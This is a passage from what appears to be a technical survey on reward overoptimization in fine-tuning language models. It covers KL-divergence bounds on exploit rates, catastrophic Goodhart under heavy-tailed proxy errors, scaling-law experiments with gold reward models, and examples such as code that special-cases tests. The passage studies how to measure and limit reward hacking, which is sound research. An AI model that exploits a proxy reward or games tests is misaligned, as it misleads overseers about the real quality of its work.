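2. The divergence within a group is never negative, so KL ≥ x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)].
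3. The largest x that satisfies this for a given budget is the highest exploit rate that the budget allows. A policy reaches it by raising all exploits by one factor and lowering everything else by another.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same inequality for a more welcome kind of rare output, to show how far a model has to move before it can reliably solve problems that it almost never solves now. A rougher version is easier to use by hand:

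x ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

If an exploit has a base probability of one in a million and the budget is 10 nats, the rough version gives a limit of 77%. The exact limit is about 76%, because at x = 0.763 the first term is 0.763 × ln(763,000) = 10.33 and the second is −0.34, for a total of 9.99 nats.

Best-of-n reaches 10 nats when n is about 59,900, and a quantilizer does when 1/q is about 22,000. The table assumes that exploits outrank everything else, which is the worst case for both methods.

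| Base probability of an exploit | Highest rate at 10 nats, any policy | Best-of-59,900 | Quantilizer, 1/q = 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 76% | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 52% | 0.006% | 0.002% |

If exploits are as common as one in 10,000, none of the three offers protection at 10 nats. If their probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the risk falls a thousandfold for best-of-n and the quantilizer, but the KL limit only falls from 76% to 52%. The KL limit depends on the logarithm of the base probability, so making the base model safer improves a KL guarantee much less than it improves the guarantee from a ratio cap.

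The procedure can reach the 76% exploit rate without an adversary or a broken algorithm. If exploits score 1 and everything else scores 0, the tilted distribution with beta of about 0.067 has a divergence of 10 nats and returns exploits 76% of the time. When honest outputs also differ in score, part of the divergence goes towards favoring the better ones, and the exploit rate depends on how much higher the exploits score. Guaranteeing from KL alone that the one-in-a-million exploit stays below 1% would require a budget of 0.08 nats, which is less than even best-of-2 uses.

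### When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed

So far, the proxy reward of an exploit has had a modest maximum. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what happens when a few outputs can get very high proxy rewards. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−at) with a > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while the Pareto distribution, whose tail is a power of t, is heavy-tailed.

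If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, Z is infinite at every beta, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist and the objective has no maximum. This can't happen to a language model with a maximum output length, because it has finitely many outputs and its reward is therefore bounded. The practical question is whether the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

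The paper's first theorem states that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative probabilities of outputs on each side of the threshold unchanged. The mean rises by roughly c or more, since a share c/t of outputs now scores at least t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/tail probability at t). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

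Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability t^−2, for t of at least 1. The base model's mean score is 2, and one output in 100 million scores above 10,000. Now move 1% of the probability to those outputs. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/10^−8) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 0.138 − 0.010 = 0.128 nats.

The mean proxy reward rises by about 100 if we count each of these outputs as scoring just 10,000, and by about 200 if they keep the base model's spread of scores above the threshold, where the average is 20,000. A policy that puts 0.01% of its probability above a threshold of a million gets the same gains with 0.002 nats of divergence. Best-of-2 uses more divergence than either policy, 0.19 nats, and raises the mean from 2 to only 2.67. If the tail were exponential, exp(−t), raising the mean by 100 would take at least 95 nats.

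The true reward hardly changes in this example, because 99% of the outputs still follow the base model's distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its mean approaches its mean under the base model as the divergence goes to zero. They call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in true reward *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The paper argues that under a fixed beta, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, so the true reward can rise too. It is more pessimistic about capping KL or adjusting beta to hold KL at a target. Once KL reaches that limit, a policy can still increase its reward by making its exploits more extreme, and it can offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its other outputs fall. The paper supports this with a toy model,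 not a proof. Bounding the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce other errors. For example, profits from trading stocks are heavy-tailed, and an agent whose reward is clipped has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the clipping limits.

Changing the optimizer doesn't remove the problem either. A quantilizer selects outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises. Best-of-n and the quantilizer still limit the size of the effect. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for tails of the form exp(−t^θ), the mean proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n.

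### What light tails guarantee

The results are much better when the tails are light. A bounded KL divergence then allows only a bounded gain in mean proxy reward, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as beta approaches zero.

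The reason is simple when the tails are as thin as a normal distribution's. Because exp((true reward + error)/beta) is the product of exp(true reward/beta) and exp(error/beta), tilting acts on the two parts separately. The true reward reaches exactly the level it would reach if it were optimized directly with the same beta. The error also rises, but this doesn't affect the true reward. The argument works only if the tilted distribution exists at every beta. If the error's tail is exp(−t), which still counts as light, Z is infinite once beta falls to 1, so beta can't approach zero.

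Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it is normally distributed for outputs of middling quality and exactly zero for all others. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large positive errors, so selecting strongly for proxy score never reaches the really good ones.

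Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. When the true reward and the error are jointly normal, selecting for a higher proxy reward keeps raising the true reward if the true reward varies more than the error. If the error varies more, the effect can reverse, even without heavy tails. With variances of 1 for the true reward and 4 for the error, and a covariance of −1.5, their formula gives an average loss of 0.25 points of true reward for each point of proxy reward gained. In their heavy-tailed case, where large errors tend to fall on outputs with low true reward, selection pushes the true reward to its minimum.

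### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They then plotted the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal and an exponential distribution. They also computed the Hill estimator, which measures how slowly a distribution's tail falls and settles on a stable value if the tail is heavy.

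The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail while the Hill estimator was consistent with a light one. Llama's texts are the more relevant test, since fine-tuning doesn't start from a base model that writes random tokens.

Random sampling reveals little about outputs too rare to appear in 30,000 draws, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it for 1% of its answers would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 in mean reward. This is the reverse of catastrophic Goodhart, because a large divergence yields almost no extra reward. But the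 search covered a tiny part of the space, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that its error is light-tailed.

Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. They then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model against these proxy scores and evaluated the results with a *gold reward model*, a stronger reward model that stands in for the true reward. Under a KL penalty with beta = 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising with divergence, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. A penalty that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily avoided the collapse.

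These powers preserve the ranking of the outputs, so they wouldn't have affected best-of-n. They also make the largest rewards much bigger relative to a fixed beta, which weakens the penalty where it is needed most. Part of the collapse may therefore come from the scale of the rewards rather than the shape of the tail.

In their other experiment, which left the scores unaltered, they trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by passing it raw token numbers without the prompt, a setup in which nonsense can score very well. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the reward distribution grew heavier during training, and the rating from a separate reward model rose and then fell. So a reward distribution can look light-tailed on the base model's outputs but no longer look that way once a policy finds the reward model's weak points. Because this setup made the reward model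 unusually easy to exploit, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Trained policies fall short of the optimum

The claims above about the tilted distribution assume ideal training. Yang and colleagues note that, in practice, best-of-n often gets more proxy reward than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives clear evidence that the algorithm is to blame. It introduces DPO, which trains a model directly on preference comparisons, without reinforcement learning, but has the same KL-regularized objective as PPO. On a task of writing text with positive sentiment, the researchers made 22 training runs with several methods and settings, and measured reward and divergence every 100 steps. PPO earned less reward than DPO at the same divergence, even when it trained on the true reward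 function, so a faulty reward model can't explain the gap. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) likewise found that its own algorithm scored higher than PPO at most KL values in a summarization task. Both comparisons are a few years old, and newer algorithms may come closer to the optimum.

The gap has several likely causes. Reinforcement learning only gets feedback on the outputs it samples, so its estimate of the best direction is noisy. All outputs share the same weights, so an update that makes one output more likely also shifts many others, which adds divergence but not necessarily reward. The network may also be unable to represent the tilted distribution, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

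A policy that gets less than the optimal proxy reward at 10 nats has still moved 10 nats, and the 76% limit applies to it unchanged, so the shortfall is not a safety margin. The policy also loses the cap that a bounded reward and a fixed beta would give the exact optimum. Limited sampling provides some protection, since training can't directly reward an exploit that is never sampled. If the exploit's probability stays at one in a million, a run of 100,000 samples has about a 10% chance of producing it at all. But that probability can rise during training when the model learns something related, and once the exploit appears, each update can make it more common.

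### Averages over prompts

The tilted distribution and the two-outcome inequality apply to one prompt at a time, but researchers usually report the divergence averaged over many prompts, as in the DPO experiments and the comparisons that Yang and colleagues describe. This average can be small even when the divergence is large on a few prompts.

Suppose a fine-tuned model has a KL divergence of 2 nats on 99% of prompts. On the other 1%, it always returns an exploit that had a one-in-a-million chance before fine-tuning, so the divergence there is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. The average is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 13.8 = 2.12 nats. The model fails completely on one prompt in a hundred, but this raises the reported average by only 0.12 nats, which is easy to mistake for noise.

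This pattern is plausible. With the same beta for every prompt, ideal training changes the model most on prompts where the proxy reward differs most between outputs, and doesn't change it at all where every output scores the same. We should therefore expect some of the largest drift on prompts where an exploit scores far above any honest answer. Zhang and colleagues state their constraint separately for each prompt, so small divergences on most prompts can't offset large ones on a few. An engineer who only knows the average can still limit how many prompts have a large divergence. Divergence is never negative, so if the average is 2 nats, at most one prompt in five can have a divergence of 10 nats or more.

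## Measuring the point where more optimization starts to hurt

The bounds in the last two sections show how much harm an optimizer could do at a given n or KL divergence, but not how much it does with a particular proxy. Usually the true reward rises at first, because a reasonable proxy is right more often than it is wrong. At some point the true reward may start to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is called *overoptimization*. The *turning point* is the n or KL divergence at which the true reward peaks, and finding it takes an experiment that measures both rewards.

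Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed the experiment that later studies have copied. The obstacle was the cost of human judgments. Small changes in quality only show up over many comparisons, and fitting a curve takes many such measurements. So a gold reward model stood in for the people:

1. The base model was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of following instructions.
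2. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. It came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on training models with human feedback.
3. The researchers sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as better. They made 100,000 such comparisons and kept 10% for testing.
4. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.
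5. They optimized the base model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, with more and more optimization.
6. They scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model and plotted the scores against KL divergence.

They also shifted the scores so that the base model averaged 0 and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. The models were far weaker than current ones, so the shapes of the curves matter more today than the numbers.

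### Every n from one batch of outputs

The obvious way to measure best-of-n is to draw n outputs, keep the one the proxy likes best, record its gold score and repeat. At n = 1,000, each data point then costs 1,000 outputs. Gao and colleagues used a cheaper estimator from Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, a paper on a question-answering model that browses the web. It takes a single batch of N outputs and averages over every possible subset of size n. Nobody has to list the subsets:

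1. Sort the N outputs by proxy reward, lowest first.
2. The output at rank i wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all rank below it. This happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.
3. Multiply each output's gold score by C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n) and add up the results.

Suppose four outputs, sorted by proxy reward, have gold scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4.

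| n | Weights, from lowest proxy reward to highest | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |

Four outputs give the whole curve, including a turning point at n = 2. The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N, but it gets noisier as n approaches N. The top output's weight is n/N, so at n = N the estimate depends on only one output per prompt. Using many prompts and a batch several times larger than the largest n of interest reduces the noise.

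The same estimator works without a gold model. Nakano and colleagues split their human comparisons in two and trained a reward model on each part. They used the first model to select the best of n samples and the second to score the selected sample. This method predicted human preferences well for n up to 64. They expected its estimates to be too optimistic at large n, because hard enough selection overoptimizes the second model as well.

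### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues wrote their curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and have different values for the two methods. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises and β how strongly the curve bends down. (This β is not the beta of a KL penalty.)

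For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The gold reward therefore peaks at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), where it equals α²/(4β). A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance at the peak, α/(2β), as the maximum gold score. The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

If α/β = 4, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats. Under the KL formula for best-of-n, this corresponds to n ≈ 147.

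| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 74% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 92% |
| 50 | 2.93 | 98% |
| 147 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 500 | 5.22 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 66% |

Any n from 50 to 500 gets within about 2% of the best result, so an engineer doesn't need to locate the peak precisely. Stopping well short of the peak also makes sense, because best-of-20 gets 92% of the peak gain with a ratio cap of 20 instead of 147.

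For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1. The gold reward therefore peaks at a KL divergence of exp(2α/β − 2), where it equals β × exp(α/β − 1). The exponential makes this peak much harder to predict than the one for best-of-n. With α/β = 2.5, the peak is at 20 nats, and if β is 10% smaller, it moves to 35. For best-of-n with α/β = 4, the same change only moves the peak from 4 nats to 4.9.

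Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the low-divergence data and extrapolated, but that was not an advance prediction in the same sense. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope but made the extrapolations substantially worse.

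They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rises roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough for a straight line to fit.

### What changes the curve

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. According to the peak formula, a smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it further out.

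More training data for the proxy also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped little. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their sizes, and found weak evidence for this.

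The size of the policy, the model optimized against the proxy, mattered little, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner.

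Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and also needed more before the gold reward fell. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A turning point in nats is therefore useful only for the method that produced it. If best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, that does not mean PPO should stop there. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, likewise warns that "not all nats are equal".

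### The KL penalty and the frontier

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, an awkward result for anyone relying on the penalty. A run with a strong penalty settled at a low divergence, where its gold reward matched that of an unpenalized run passing through the same divergence. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers turned the penalty off for all their other experiments.

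They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, which were mostly PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version, which slows the drift from the base model even in their runs with no explicit penalty.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes the opposite position, that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that staying near the base model helps only to the extent that the proxy is reliable on the outputs found there. The different results could come from different settings, so an engineer can't assume either one without testing it. In principle, a simple test is to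 train with and without the penalty and compare gold rewards at equal KL divergence.

The 2025 paper also tested a method that holds the proxy reward near a chosen level. The gold reward kept changing while the proxy reward stayed near that level. So the proxy reward alone may not reveal the turning point, even to someone who knows what the proxy reward was when an earlier run peaked.

### Why the curve bends

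Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curve with two kinds of error. The first is noise. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Outputs with high proxy rewards then tend to have both high quality and lucky noise. For each extra point of proxy reward, the average true reward rises by

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

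If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained is real. Independent noise of this kind therefore only slows the rise.

The second kind of error appears when the outputs no longer resemble the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep scoring answers higher as they get longer, without limit. Mild optimization then picks fuller answers, but strong optimization picks answers far longer than any in the training data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

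They attribute most of the shortfall in α to noise, and most of β, which bends the curve, to unfamiliar outputs. The steady fall in β for larger proxies would then mean that larger reward models score unfamiliar outputs more accurately. This reading is sensible, but they did not test the two causes separately. As the previous section described, errors that are heavy-tailed or that depend on the true reward can also produce a decline, even without unfamiliar outputs.

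*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that overrating every output by the same amount does no harm under best-of-n, because it doesn't change their ranking. The harm depends on how the error differs between the outputs that optimization favors and the rest.

### One turning point or several

For best-of-n, the shape of the curve depends only on how the average true reward changes with the proxy percentile u. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single peak or trough. The paper distinguishes four cases by whether the true reward rises or falls with u at each end of the ranking.

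| At the bottom of the ranking | At the top | As n grows, the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | keeps improving |
| rises | falls | improves, then declines ("reward hacking") |
| falls | rises | declines, then improves ("reward grokking") |
| falls | falls | declines from the start |

The paper illustrates the second case with 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy reward equaled the true reward except among the top-ranked answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. As n increased, the true reward from best-of-n sampling peaked and then declined.

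However, the theorem is false as stated. Suppose that the average true reward at percentile u is 20u − 36u² + 19u³. It rises until about the 41st percentile, falls until about the 85th and then rises again. The average of u^k under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so the expected true reward is easy to compute:

- n = 1: 2.75
- n = 2: 2.93
- n = 10: 2.80
- n = 100: 2.95

It goes up, down and up again. The proof relies on a result about averaging a fixed function with weights that change with n, but the function in the proof also changes with n.

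A narrower version does hold. Write r(u) for the average true reward at percentile u, and r′(u) for its slope.

1. Integrating by parts, the expected true reward under best-of-n is r(1) − ∫ r′(u) u^n du, with u running from 0 to 1.
2. Its rate of change with n is therefore ∫ r′(u) × (−ln u) × u^n du.
3. Since −ln u is positive, the fixed part of this integral, r′(u) × (−ln u), has the same sign as r′(u). The weight u^n only shifts the emphasis towards the top of the ranking as n grows. The result that the original proof relied on now applies, and it implies that the rate of change can't switch sign more often than r′(u) does.

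So if the true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking, the curve has at most one peak or trough. Even then, the true reward's slopes at the two ends of the ranking don't determine which case applies. For example, a true reward of 1 + 0.2u − u² rises over the bottom tenth of the ranking and falls above it. This would fall under "reward hacking" in the table, but the expected true reward already drops from 0.77 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 2.

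As a real proxy's score rises, the gold reward can easily change direction twice. For example, a test suite might rank honest partial solutions sensibly, score programs that special-case a few tests above them, and score complete solutions highest. A dip in gold reward at n = 10 therefore doesn't show that larger values are worse, and a curve still rising at n = 16 may have more than one peak later on. With the batch estimator, checking every n that might be used takes little extra work.

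### Later tests of the curves

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. They also explain why the gold reward should rise with the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that the true reward is normally distributed under the base model with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a policy with divergence KL can raise the average true reward by at most

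KL/t + tσ²/2.

Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2 × KL), or about 1.41σd. The bound holds even for a perfect proxy, so at a KL of 4 nats the gain is at most 2.83 standard deviations.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues' main finding is that the peak gold reward, over all the values of n they tried, grows linearly with √(ln M), where M is that number. Returns therefore diminish rapidly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by 1.02, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost equally well. The rule also held when they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate the tilted distribution and, with slightly more scatter, when a third of the labels were wrong.

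Their theory suggests letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of *relevant* comparisons. This doesn't yet give a usable number, because the relevant share is a stylized quantity in the model that nobody can measure from a dataset. They also did not refit the falling part of Gao and colleagues' curves, so their results support the rise and the effect of data but provide little evidence about what happens beyond the peak.

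Overoptimization also occurs in methods with no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to fine-tune Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested seven KL penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to judge quality. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so a developer who routinely trains for one full pass may go past the peak.

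The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the *best-of-n* formula, fitted about equally well. The data don't show which formula is better, although the two formulas can imply very different turning points outside the measured range. They are therefore safer for smoothing measurements than for extrapolating from them. *RePO* (2025) fitted the same curve to another direct method, using the average margin between preferred and rejected answers in place of divergence.

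In these experiments the smallest model overoptimized soonest. In DPO the policy also acts as its own reward model, so shrinking the policy shrinks the proxy too, and Gao and colleagues found that small proxies are easier to overoptimize. The result therefore need not contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters.

A more recent study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), gives a different answer again. Raychev and colleagues trained creative-writing models with online DPO, in which a judge model picks the better of two fresh stories at each step. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best when the recording ended, at about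 step 460. With verdict-only judges, larger policies did better. Raychev and colleagues measured training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured divergence, so a larger policy may just reach the same divergence in fewer steps. Either way, a stopping step tuned on a small policy could be far too late for a large one.

Raychev and colleagues also found that reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only judges on a fixed set of stories, but verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Among checkpoints of one reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. These results count against the idea that a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts how well it stands up to optimization. In the penalty sweep, the weakest penalty gave the best result. Peak gold ratings rose from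 357 at a beta of 0.1 to 1,122 at 0.002, on a scale like the one used for chess. Those runs probably never reached the point where more optimization starts to hurt. Raychev and colleagues decline to infer a safe divergence from them, because the stored KL values had been smoothed and some were negative.

Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh outputs as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues applied their formula to this case, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that distances add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds would then raise the gold reward by β × d × ln k, and each round would contribute the same amount. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied this kind of repeated retraining. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining slows overoptimization but the gains shrink from round to round,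 so the assumption of constant coefficients looks too optimistic.

### What a gold reward model leaves out

All these experiments measure success with another model. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation, since their setup captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. One of their examples shows the problem with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. At n = 1,000 it was a tornado, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Scores on a single prompt can be this irregular, and the smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts.

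A gold model that resembles the proxy can miss errors the two share. Raychev and colleagues' gold model was a verdict-only judge from the same family as their proxies. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only checkpoint began with the same line, and the gold model still rated that checkpoint highly. When a different judge compared stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the verdict-only ones in 42 of 80 cases, a result chance could explain. A turning point is more believable if the gold model comes from a different family and people check a sample of outputs on both sides of the peak.

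*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* argues that comparing mean proxy and gold rewards misses discrepancies among the highest-scoring outputs, which influence training most. It compares the full distributions of the two rewards instead.

The models in the 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may no longer hold once models can do this, and that the change could be sudden rather than gradual. A curve fitted to a weaker model would not predict a sudden change, so an engineer has to repeat the measurement for each new base model.

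## How few samples or how little divergence exploits need

How soon selection becomes harmful depends mostly on how often the base model produces exploits and how often it produces honest outputs that score as high. Estimates of these two rates are enough to calculate the n or beta at which exploits dominate the outputs.

### Exploits that outrank everything else

Suppose exploits have a total probability of p under the base model and always get the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n then returns an exploit whenever at least one of its n draws is an exploit. All n draws miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so

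exploit rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

When np is small, the rate is close to np, the maximum the ratio cap allows. The rate passes one half near n = 0.69/p.

Suppose fine-tuning uses a KL penalty with coefficient beta, and every exploit scores higher than every other output by the same margin, called the lead. The tilted distribution multiplies the odds of an exploit by exp(lead/beta). If exploits have probability p under the base model, they make up half of the outputs when exp(lead/beta) = (1 − p)/p.

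| Base probability of an exploit | n at which best-of-n returns exploits half the time | KL divergence at that n (nats) | Lead at which the tilted distribution is half exploits | KL divergence at that lead (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 3.2 | 4.6 × beta | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 5.5 | 6.9 × beta | 2.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 | 7.8 | 9.2 × beta | 3.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 693,000 | 12.4 | 13.8 × beta | 6.2 |

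If exploits are made ten times rarer, best-of-n can use ten times as many samples at the same risk, but under a KL penalty the reward lead that exploits need grows by only 2.3 × beta. In the simplified coding example, where exploits lead by 0.4, they make up half of the outputs at beta = 0.087 if their base probability is 1%, and at beta = 0.058 if it is 0.1%.

Exploits also come to dominate much more suddenly under a KL penalty. With a base probability of 0.1%, the share of exploits in best-of-n rises from 9% to 91% as n increases 25-fold, from 95 to about 2,400. Halving beta produces the same rise in the tilted distribution.

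Best-of-n uses about twice as much divergence to reach the same exploit rate because it also sorts the honest outputs by score.

True reward starts to fall long before exploits reach one half. Suppose exploits are worth 0, honest outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in quality, and the proxy ranks the honest outputs correctly. The expected true reward is the chance of drawing no exploit times the average quality of the best of n honest outputs:

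(1 − p)^n × n/(n + 1).

Expected true reward peaks near n = 1/√p, which is about 10 draws if each draw has a 1% chance of being an exploit, 31 if the chance is 0.1%, and 100 if it is 0.01%. Making exploits a hundred times rarer therefore raises the best n only tenfold. With p = 1%, expected true reward is 0.82 at n = 10 and 0.49 at n = 69. After the tenth draw, each further draw improves the best honest output by less than 1% but still carries a 1% risk of an exploit.

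Estimating p directly takes a lot of reading if exploits are rare. Suppose an engineer wants to be 95% confident that best-of-16 returns exploits less than 5% of the time. This requires p to be below about 0.32%, so the engineer would have to inspect about 935 base-model outputs and find no exploits. Alternatively, the engineer could inspect 59 best-of-16 answers, and finding no exploits among them would give the same confidence that the rate is below 5%. Producing those answers takes 944 generations, so this method needs about as much computation but much less reading.

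The formula assumes that every prompt has the same p. An average of 1% could mean that every prompt has a 1% chance of an exploit, in which case best-of-69 returns exploits half the time. It could also mean that one prompt in a hundred always produces exploits and the others never do, in which case the rate stays at 1% for every n. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found large differences between prompts in the rate of correct answers, rather than exploits. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a single answer from Llama-3-8B is correct 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten draws would include a correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

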